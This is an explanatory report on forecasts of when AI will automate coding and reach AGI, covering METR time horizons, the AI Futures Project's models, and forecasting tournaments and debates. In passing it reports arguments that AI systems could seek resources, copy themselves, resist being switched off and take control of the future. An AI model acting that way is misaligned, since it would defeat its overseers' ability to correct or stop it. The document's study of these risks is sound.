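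It is harder to know whether the line will stay straight. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The 50% column starts at the limit of what METR can measure, and every later point is beyond it. The 80% column starts from a more reliable measurement, but METR will soon run out of suitable tasks for it too. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have given up measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks are expensive to build and to time. In that case, he wrote, nobody could tell whether the horizon was still growing steadily or shooting up.

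### What the straight line leaves out

An AI that succeeds half the time is not much use as an unsupervised engineer. If the curve through Mythos's two horizons also holds at higher success rates, its 99% horizon is about four minutes. A 99% horizon of one work-year is then nearly 15 doublings away, or about five years at one doubling every four months. METR's curve probably isn't accurate that far from its middle, and companies can make an unreliable AI useful by checking its output. But the required success rate can still shift the forecast date by more than two years.

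The spacing of the doublings matters just as much. Lifland and Kokotajlo argue that if AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, the horizon must at some point become infinite. An exponential trend never does that, so they prefer a superexponential one, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes *d* months and each one takes *b* times as long as the one before, then *n* doublings take

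$$t_n=d\,\frac{1-b^n}{1-b}$$

With *d* = 4 and *n* = 7, a ratio of 0.9 shortens the wait from 28 months to 21. It also makes the horizon infinite after 40 months, because infinitely many doublings fit into that time. A ratio of 1.1, which could result from a shortage of computing power, lengthens the wait to 38 months.

Kokotajlo tested this in December 2025. Replacing his superexponential trend with an exponential one moved his forecast for the automated coder five years later, to 2034. Using the recent four-month doubling time with the exponential trend brought it back to 2030. The seven years of data do not yet show which trend is right. He noted that progress had sped up since 2024, which fits a superexponential trend, but it had also sped up on other benchmarks where nobody expects an infinite score. He thought it more likely that companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning,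 which is training by trial and error, and would soon be unable to keep expanding it so fast.

METR's measurements also have flaws that a longer series wouldn't fix. Kokotajlo noted that more skilled people seem to have done the longer tasks, which distorts the comparison between short and long tasks. METR's way of fitting its curve can also give a model a shorter time horizon when it gets better at some tasks.

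### Why two forecasters with one model disagree

In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They use the same equations and data, so the two-year difference must come from the values they enter or what they do with the result.

The different input values explain the smaller part of the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts. Kokotajlo took the doubling time to be four months and Lifland 4.5, a difference of about five months over ten doublings. The larger part probably comes from how far each trusts the model. In December, the model gave late 2030 with Lifland's values, but he moved his median to mid-2032 because he expected unknown mistakes and thought a shortage of training data might slow progress in a way the model doesn't include. An earlier model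 had given December 2028 for a similar milestone. Lifland had forecast 2030 instead, and he now thought 2030 had been the better answer. Kokotajlo felt that the automated coder could not be more than five years away, but he distrusted that feeling enough to leave his median at the model's result of late 2029.

In December, about one year of the gap came from their inputs and a year and a half came from Lifland's correction. That correction is a judgment about what the model leaves out, similar to the hunches that explicit models are supposed to replace.

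Both medians moved about a year and a half earlier between December and April. Kokotajlo had shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and had cut the 80% horizon he requires from three years to one after seeing what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do. On a straight line, the first change would bring the date forward by about 18 months and the second by about six. A straight line from an hour and a half, the best result before Mythos, reaches one work-year in the second half of 2029. His median was a year earlier than that, presumably because his trend bends upward and AI contributes to its own development.

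Their forecasts for AGI go back further, and the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reconstructs them from old posts and surveys. The last row of this table applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group reported in April.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
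| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | 31 years |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 years |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 3 years |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 | 4 years |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | 4 years |

The gap between the forecasters shrank by 28 years before they had the current model, almost entirely because Lifland changed his forecast. He first assumed that people who work on AI safety are biased toward short timelines. He changed his mind as AI improved faster on mathematics tests than he had predicted. He shortened his timeline again in 2024, and he thinks one reason was that he was spending a lot of time with people who had shorter timelines. Because forecasters can influence each other in this way, the closeness of their current forecasts is only partly evidence that the shorter dates are right.

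Kokotajlo had earlier made a large change to his own forecast. His 2018 forecast on Metaculus implies a median of about 2070. By November 2020, he gave a 50% chance that "the point of no return" would come by 2030, which may not be quite the same event. The shift of around 40 years is smaller than Russell's but took less than three years.

### Engineers' speed and company revenue

In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project called the time horizon's weaknesses "huge", because it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. The group, which now included Brendan Halstead as a third forecaster, added two other ways to estimate the date.

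Their favorite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. If today's uplift is *U*₀, the automated coder's is *U*₁ and the doubling time is *d*, the wait is

$$t=d\,\log_2\frac{U_1-1}{U_0-1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for the automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. These give 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, ending in May 2028. His estimate of today's uplift combines sources that disagree badly, and each would give a different date.

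| Source for today's uplift | Uplift | Automated coder, with Kokotajlo's other values |
|---|---|---|
| METR's study of developers, lowest result | 1.04 | April 2030 |
| Private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for AI research labor as a whole | 1.7 | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo's median | 2 | May 2028 |
| Survey of Anthropic's staff, April 2026 | 4 | September 2027 |

METR's figure is probably too low, because developers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part in its study. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many developers now run several AI agents on different tasks at once, so the time spent on each task no longer shows how much they get done. Anthropic's figure is probably too high, since it consists of employees' impressions of their own company's product.

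The doubling time has a weak basis too. Anthropic's surveys suggest that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which means the amount above 1 doubled every two months. But the earlier number is a median among 30 especially heavy users of the company's coding tool, and the later one is a geometric mean from another survey. The forecast lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly because he respects Lifland and Greenblatt's impression that uplift has grown more slowly.

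The other new method uses revenue. So far, the leading AI company's annualized revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks and was rising by about 15 points a year. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, but the method assumes this will slow to five to seven times a year. It also requires a guess about how much a company would earn when it has just built an automated coder. Revenue is easy to measure and requires somebody to find the AI worth paying for, but it also rises when a company devotes more of its chips to customers.

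All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found striking because he had guessed the inputs without working out the results. He took the agreement as a reason for slightly more confidence, but it is a fairly weak reason. The same people chose the inputs for all three methods, the methods share a model of how computing power and research will grow, and the authors concede that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before he chose his values for the full one.

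Overall, their medians were only slightly earlier than in April, with Kokotajlo's still around the first half of 2028 and Lifland's around 2030. With Halstead's inputs, the model gave the automated coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. He thought the model was overconfident and lowered these to 60% and 80%.

The group also clarified that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for government intervention and other slowdowns, although some of the forecasters had not allowed for them. If a government or the companies slow AI development, the automated coder could arrive well after 2028 even if Kokotajlo judged the technology correctly.

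### Whether AI speeds up AI research

The most disputed part of these models is a feedback loop in which AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more. AGI could follow the automated coder within months if the loop is strong, but the automated coder may be only another useful product if the loop is weak.

Lifland and his coauthors have already had to weaken this loop once. They published an earlier model in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI automates AI research and superintelligence follows quickly. With Lifland's median values, the December 2025 model put a superhuman coder about five years later than the superexponential version of the earlier model did. They attribute two of the five years to a smaller effect of AI on its own research, one year to counting experiments as well as labor, one to slower growth in computing power and staff, and about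 one to revised inputs. Part of the change corrected a programming error, and part corrected an unintended assumption that software improvements never get harder to find. They say these modeling changes moved their views more than any new evidence about AI did.

Even after coding is automated, research still requires choosing which experiments to run and having the chips to run them. In the December model, progress after the automated coder therefore depends mostly on "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, but good ideas become harder to find.

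How quickly AI speeds up research depends on whether successive doublings of research speed take less time or more. Suppose that, once AI does all the research, the first doubling takes six months. Five doublings take 17 months if each takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, and 45 months if each takes 1.2 times as long. The *AI 2027* model used a ratio of 0.7. In the December model, the median ratio is 1.2 if taste is the only thing that improves. But in 38% of that model's simulations, improvements in taste alone make successive doublings shorter, and in 17% the doublings shorten at least as quickly as in *AI 2027*.

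The writer Ramez Naam doubts that the loop has started. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat, even as benchmark scores keep rising. The AI Futures forecasters expect AI progress to look roughly exponential for some time and to accelerate only as the automated coder approaches, so the absence of an explosion in 2026 is what they predicted. That makes their model hard to refute before the automated coder arrives. But flat results on real research would be harder for them to explain than steady progress, because their preferred method requires the help AI gives researchers with coding to double every few months.

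In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and computing power, Oxford philosopher Toby Ord said he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He has argued that much recent progress came from expanding reinforcement learning and letting models reason for longer, both of which soon become very expensive. Kokotajlo gave nearly the same argument in December and thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. By April, the newest models had stayed on the fast trend, and he shortened his doubling time. This doesn't refute Ord, who didn't expect the slowdown until 2027 or later. The model allows computing power to grow more slowly in later years, so they disagree about when slower growth will start to matter and how far better algorithms can make up for it.

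Some critics, including LeCun, think current AI systems lack something essential. Kokotajlo is mostly unconvinced, because AI has overcome one supposed limit after another for ten years. He takes two limits seriously, AI's inability to keep learning on the job and its need for enormous amounts of data. But he thinks today's methods might automate AI research without overcoming either, and the automated researchers could then look for the missing ideas. If he is right, a missing breakthrough would delay AGI much less than Russell assumed in 2019. But if AI research itself requires the missing abilities, AI cannot automate it without them.

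Forecasters also disagree about what benchmarks measure. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* names this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades. Like LEAP's experts, a forecaster can expect high scores soon and still expect AGI late. In Epoch's data, though, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores.

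The authors also compare their scenario with actual events. In August, they estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, up from about 65% in April. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. Kokotajlo moved his median only one month earlier because of this. The estimate depends on which indicators they average, and they dropped some older ones between the two updates. They kept a survey of public attention to AI, which has little to do with how fast the technology improves.

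### Medians and ranges

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the automated coder are two years apart, but each of them considers a much wider range of dates possible. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. These dates span more than 57 years, over twenty times the gap between the two forecasters' medians at the time.

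| Forecaster | Event | 10% date | Median date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder | Mid-2027 | Mid-2032 | 2085 |
| Kokotajlo, as quoted by Ord in 2026 | AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2027 | 2030 | After 2050 |
| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | 2029 | 2038 | 2126 |

The last two rows come from Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026). He defines transformative AI as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His median is eight years later than Kokotajlo's, but most of Kokotajlo's range lies inside his. Ord thinks the usual debate between short and long timelines is a mistake, because informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range. He also suspects that some apparent disagreements arise because people describe different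 parts of the same distribution. For example, one person can warn that AI could transform the world within a few years without contradicting another who says it will more likely take ten or twenty.

A commenter on Ord's essay reported still wider ranges for superintelligence forecasts from January 2026. Kokotajlo's 10% and 90% dates were 2027 and 2195, 168 years apart, and Lifland's were 2028 and 2165, 137 years apart. These dates apparently come from the AI Futures Project's charts. Kokotajlo's 90% date is hard to reconcile with the 6% chance he gave a few weeks earlier that there would be no AGI even in 2050. For both figures to hold, he would have to give at least a 4% chance that AGI arrives by 2050 and superintelligence still doesn't exist in 2195. Lifland's 90% date is easier to believe, since he already put the 90% date for the automated coder at 2085.

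The ranges extend so far because, in the models, computing power and research staff grow quickly now but more slowly in later decades. If AI needs a thousand times more effective compute than expected, the last factor of ten can therefore take much longer than the first. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that forecasters may become less certain if timelines look longer, because the same uncertainty then covers more years.

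Readers often overlook these ranges. *AI 2027* took its date from Kokotajlo's median when he began writing, as Lifland recalls in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026). By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and 2027 was the year he thought most likely. When the group published its new model, several newspapers compared that most likely year with the new median and reported a long delay. Some also attributed the date on the group's website to Kokotajlo, although it came from Lifland's inputs. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had actually moved by two to three years, from 2028 to the end of 2030.

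The medians still matter to the forecasters, even though their ranges are wide. In the comments on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader noted that Kokotajlo's median for AGI was now less than two and a half years away and that his and Lifland's forecasts still weren't converging. Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning". Another commenter, apparently one of his co-authors, said it was "increasingly causing me angst" and that they should discuss it more among themselves.

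## Forecasters who tried to resolve their disagreement

Kokotajlo and Lifland are colleagues and share a model, which makes their differences easier to settle. Other forecasters started much further apart. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a large tournament in 2022 and a smaller series of debates in 2023, and in 2025 the *AI 2027* team wrote a joint statement with two of its critics.

### The 2022 tournament

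The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT came out. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in fields including AI, nuclear weapons and biology. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction to produce forecasts that both groups could accept.

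The tournament had four stages, in which participants worked in teams to refine their forecasts and written reasons. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, there were prizes for good explanations, which the institute hoped would make other people's forecasts more accurate too.

Forecasters can't easily be rewarded for accurate forecasts about 2100 while they are still alive. The institute used reciprocal scoring. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock 2022) describes this method as a test of how well people predict other forecasters' judgments. If a participant expects the others to answer 30%, she scores best by predicting 30%, even if her own probability is 60%. This encourages her to think about what well-informed people would conclude, but it can't show whether they would be right.

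Two questions concerned AGI. The first was when a single AI system would pass four tests: a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, questions from many fields, interview-level programming problems, and learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. The second was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists.

| Group | Median date for the four tests (90% range) | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
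|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 (2035–2120) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 2046 (2029–2097) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts | 2046 (2029–2100) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The AI experts' figures come from only nine people for the tests and five for Bostrom.

The superforecasters' median date for the four tests was 14 years later than the experts', but the superforecasters' own answers to the two questions were further apart than that. If their probability on the Bostrom question rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2100, it reaches 50% in about 2077, 17 years later than their median date for the tests.

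A follow-up survey that winter produced an even larger difference. The same straight-line estimate puts the superforecasters' chance of Bostrom's affirmation by 2070 at 42%. In the survey, they gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labor or would transform the world as profoundly. They gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by then. The comparison is rough because more superforecasters answered the survey than the Bostrom question, and the survey offered no rewards or discussion.

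Some experts also contradicted themselves in the survey. Their median chance of such a growth year was 16% by 2070 but only 10% by 2100. If the same 58 people answered both questions, at least one must have given a lower probability for the later date. Experts may not have a settled opinion even when they are all asked the same precisely worded question.

### What the teams argued

Teams that expected AI early pointed to the language and image models of the previous two years, and to the possibility that larger versions would need no new theory. Some thought they should defer to people who had long studied the question, such as Ajeya Cotra, who had just moved her forecast earlier.

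Teams that expected it late doubted that skill at separate tasks would add up to general ability, expected training data to run short, and thought spending could not keep growing so fast. One team cited the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued that even the best systems were still highly specialized. Another noted that nobody was likely to build a machine for exactly these four tests, so the *Montezuma's Revenge* test might not be passed until a much more capable system could learn the game incidentally.

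Some arguments could support either later or earlier timelines. War, for example, could stop research or start an arms race. One team mentioned that we might be living in a simulation whose operators would block AGI.

One team whose explanation Hadshar collected traced its main disagreement to "projecting from very recent trends compared to taking the long view". The long view was that people had been making optimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years and had often overlooked the difficulties.

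Discussion brought the superforecasters closer together. Between the start and end of the tournament, the standard deviation of their median dates for the four tests fell by 38%, while the AI experts' rose by 35%. On the Bostrom question, the superforecasters' standard deviation fell by 42% and the AI experts' tripled. One person changing their mind could cause that in a group of five, so this is weak evidence that experts become more divided when they talk.

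The groups disagreed far more about risk than about dates. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. The difference in their timelines can't explain this. The experts' date of 2046 leaves 54 years in the century, and the superforecasters' date of 2060 leaves 40. If the risk were proportional to the years remaining, the experts' figure would be only about a third higher.

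### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Both groups had underestimated AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
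|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030. The experts were closer, but this may be because experts tend to expect rapid change in their own field, rather than because they understood AI better. Climate experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, and progress there was slower than either group predicted. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median climate expert $3.50.

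Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual members did not beat a simple rule that continued the existing trend, or even one that predicted no change. Those rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risk, so the results don't show which group to believe about extinction.

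### Eight weeks of debate

Critics thought the tournament might have failed to change minds because it was too shallow. One participant complained that teams wrote fewer comments as the months passed, and another hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about extinction from AI before, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also considering a dozen other questions.

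The institute therefore chose 22 people for a more intensive project in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists worried about AI, whom the institute found partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online and in pairs on video calls, usually with a moderator, and had to summarize each other's views.

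Both groups explained the other's views well. Skeptics said the concerned participants thought AI systems with almost any goal would seek resources and resist being switched off, and concerned participants explained the skeptics' argument that killing everyone would be very hard. Misunderstanding therefore seems unlikely to be the main reason they disagreed, although Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to develop.

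Participants debated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Not all of this small change was due to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously.

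### Questions that would change both sides' minds

The participants and organizers collected about 250 ideas for questions whose answers might move the two sides closer together. Nearly all the answers were due by 2030. For the most promising questions, participants estimated the probability of each event and the probability they would give to catastrophe if that event happened.

One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%. Learning the answer would be expected to reduce the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

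That seems discouraging, but part of the reason is arithmetic. If *U* is the catastrophe and *C* is the event that might change someone's mind, their probabilities have to satisfy

$$P(U)=P(C)\,P(U\mid C)+\bigl(1-P(C)\bigr)P(U\mid \text{not }C)$$

A skeptic who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance, and would raise it to 1% if *C* happened, can't give *C* more than a 10% chance, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Anyone with a very low estimate must think they are unlikely to ever raise it much, however open-minded they are. The 5% is also for a single question. The organizers didn't ask how people would respond to several surprises together, which could change their minds much more.

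The two sides also wanted different evidence. Skeptics would respond most to demonstrations of harmful behavior and progress in lethal technology, while concerned participants would respond most to war between major powers or progress in making AI safe. For each group, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether its own peers would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the skeptics and safety researchers for the concerned group. If each group waits for its peers to change their minds first, the disagreement may last a long time.

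### Agreement about AI, disagreement about its effects

The groups differed much less about when powerful AI would exist than about what it would do.

| Question | Concerned group's median | Skeptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves novel mathematics problems by 2030 | 10% | 20% |
| AI surpasses humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Economic growth above 15% in a year before 2070 | 43% | 2% |
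| Year by which AI has displaced humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The skeptics were slightly more confident than their opponents that powerful AI would arrive by 2100. The groups may still have disagreed by decades about the date, and some skeptics said that AGI would take longer than the experts thought.

The 405-year gap in the last row is therefore not a gap between AGI timelines. Skeptics thought some tasks would continue to require people, and that an AI would need physical abilities as well as intelligence to take control. The concerned group expected AI to gain power over humans much sooner after surpassing them at most intellectual work.

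The two groups also agreed more about the longer term. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make people's lives very bad. The skeptics' estimates for this century were low mostly because they expected such dangers to come later.

### The joint statement of 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor, whose doubts had come up in the tournament, set out their view in the April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large effects spread over decades. They distinguish three steps: inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and institutions to change how they work. Better models speed up the first step far more than the last, which depends on regulation, trust and reorganization. Adoption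 is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals.

*AI 2027*, from the same month, mostly avoids this delay because its feedback loop runs inside AI companies, which can use their own systems immediately without waiting for hospitals to buy them. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about hospitals but wrong about AI research. But *AI 2027* also has the resulting superintelligence change the outside world quickly, and the two sides disagree about whether it could.

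In November 2025, the two teams published a list of points they agreed on. They wrote that AI will be at least as important as the internet and will behave like a normal technology until there is strong AGI, but that strong AGI built and deployed in the near future would not be normal. Both teams expected AI to master most existing benchmarks soon, but accepted that it might still fail at mundane tasks and that strong AGI might not arrive this decade. They also agreed that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably pursue the goals people intend.

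These points suggest what would count against each side. If strong AGI were widely deployed by 2030, Narayanan and Kapoor could no longer call AI a normal technology. If AI systems were still failing at everyday office tasks by then, or had taken over AI research without speeding it up much, the scenario in *AI 2027* would look badly mistaken. High benchmark scores wouldn't refute either side, because both predicted them.

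The teams still disagreed about the next decade. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would radically transform the world within about ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected steady economic improvement of a familiar kind.

### Why they still disagree

Different assumptions about how fast technology changes societies explain much of the disagreement about AI's effects. In the 2023 debates, skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Their opponents started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. These starting points fit the probabilities the two groups gave for explosive growth, 2% among skeptics and 43% among their opponents. They don't explain the 14-year gap in the tournament nearly as well, because a machine can pass a Turing test and play *Montezuma's Revenge* without changing society.

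Trust in trend lines explains that gap better. The team that named this explanation is one source of support for it, and Cotra's model is another. The institute kept her estimate of the computation that transformative AI would require and replaced some of her other inputs with the superforecasters' forecasts. Hadshar reports that this lowered the chance that developers could afford that computation by 2050 from 46% to 20%. Since the requirement was the same in both versions, the drop must come from different forecasts of how quickly the available computation would grow.

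Both sides extrapolate from past trends, the skeptics from a long record of gradual change and failed predictions about AI, and their opponents from a few years of very fast progress. Extrapolating from the recent progress predicted benchmark results after 2022 more accurately, but it may not work well for the rest of the economy. The fast progress also may not last. Hastings-Woodhouse points out in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* that computing power probably can't keep growing at its current rate after about 2030, because clusters of chips would cost around $1 trillion.

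It is also possible that the two sides haven't yet seen enough events that would distinguish their views. Suppose somebody trusts the tournament's AI experts (*A*) and its superforecasters (*B*) equally. After an event *E*, the ratio of her trust in them should be

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}$$

| Event | AI experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Trust in the AI experts afterwards |
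|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 79% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| Bostrom doesn't affirm AGI by 2030 | 91% | 99% | 48% |

The Olympiad result should have moved her a fair way towards the experts on AI progress. But she will learn almost nothing about which group to trust if 2030 passes without Bostrom affirming AGI, because forecasts of 2046 and 2060 make similar predictions about 2030, and both groups thought this by far the more likely outcome.

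Events may have narrowed the gap between the groups, though. In the institute's LEAP panel in 2026, the superforecasters' median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts', whereas in the tournament their date for the four tests had been 14 years later. The two surveys had different panels and definitions, so the reversal is only suggestive, but the superforecasters seem to have changed their views more over four years of AI developments than during four months of debate.
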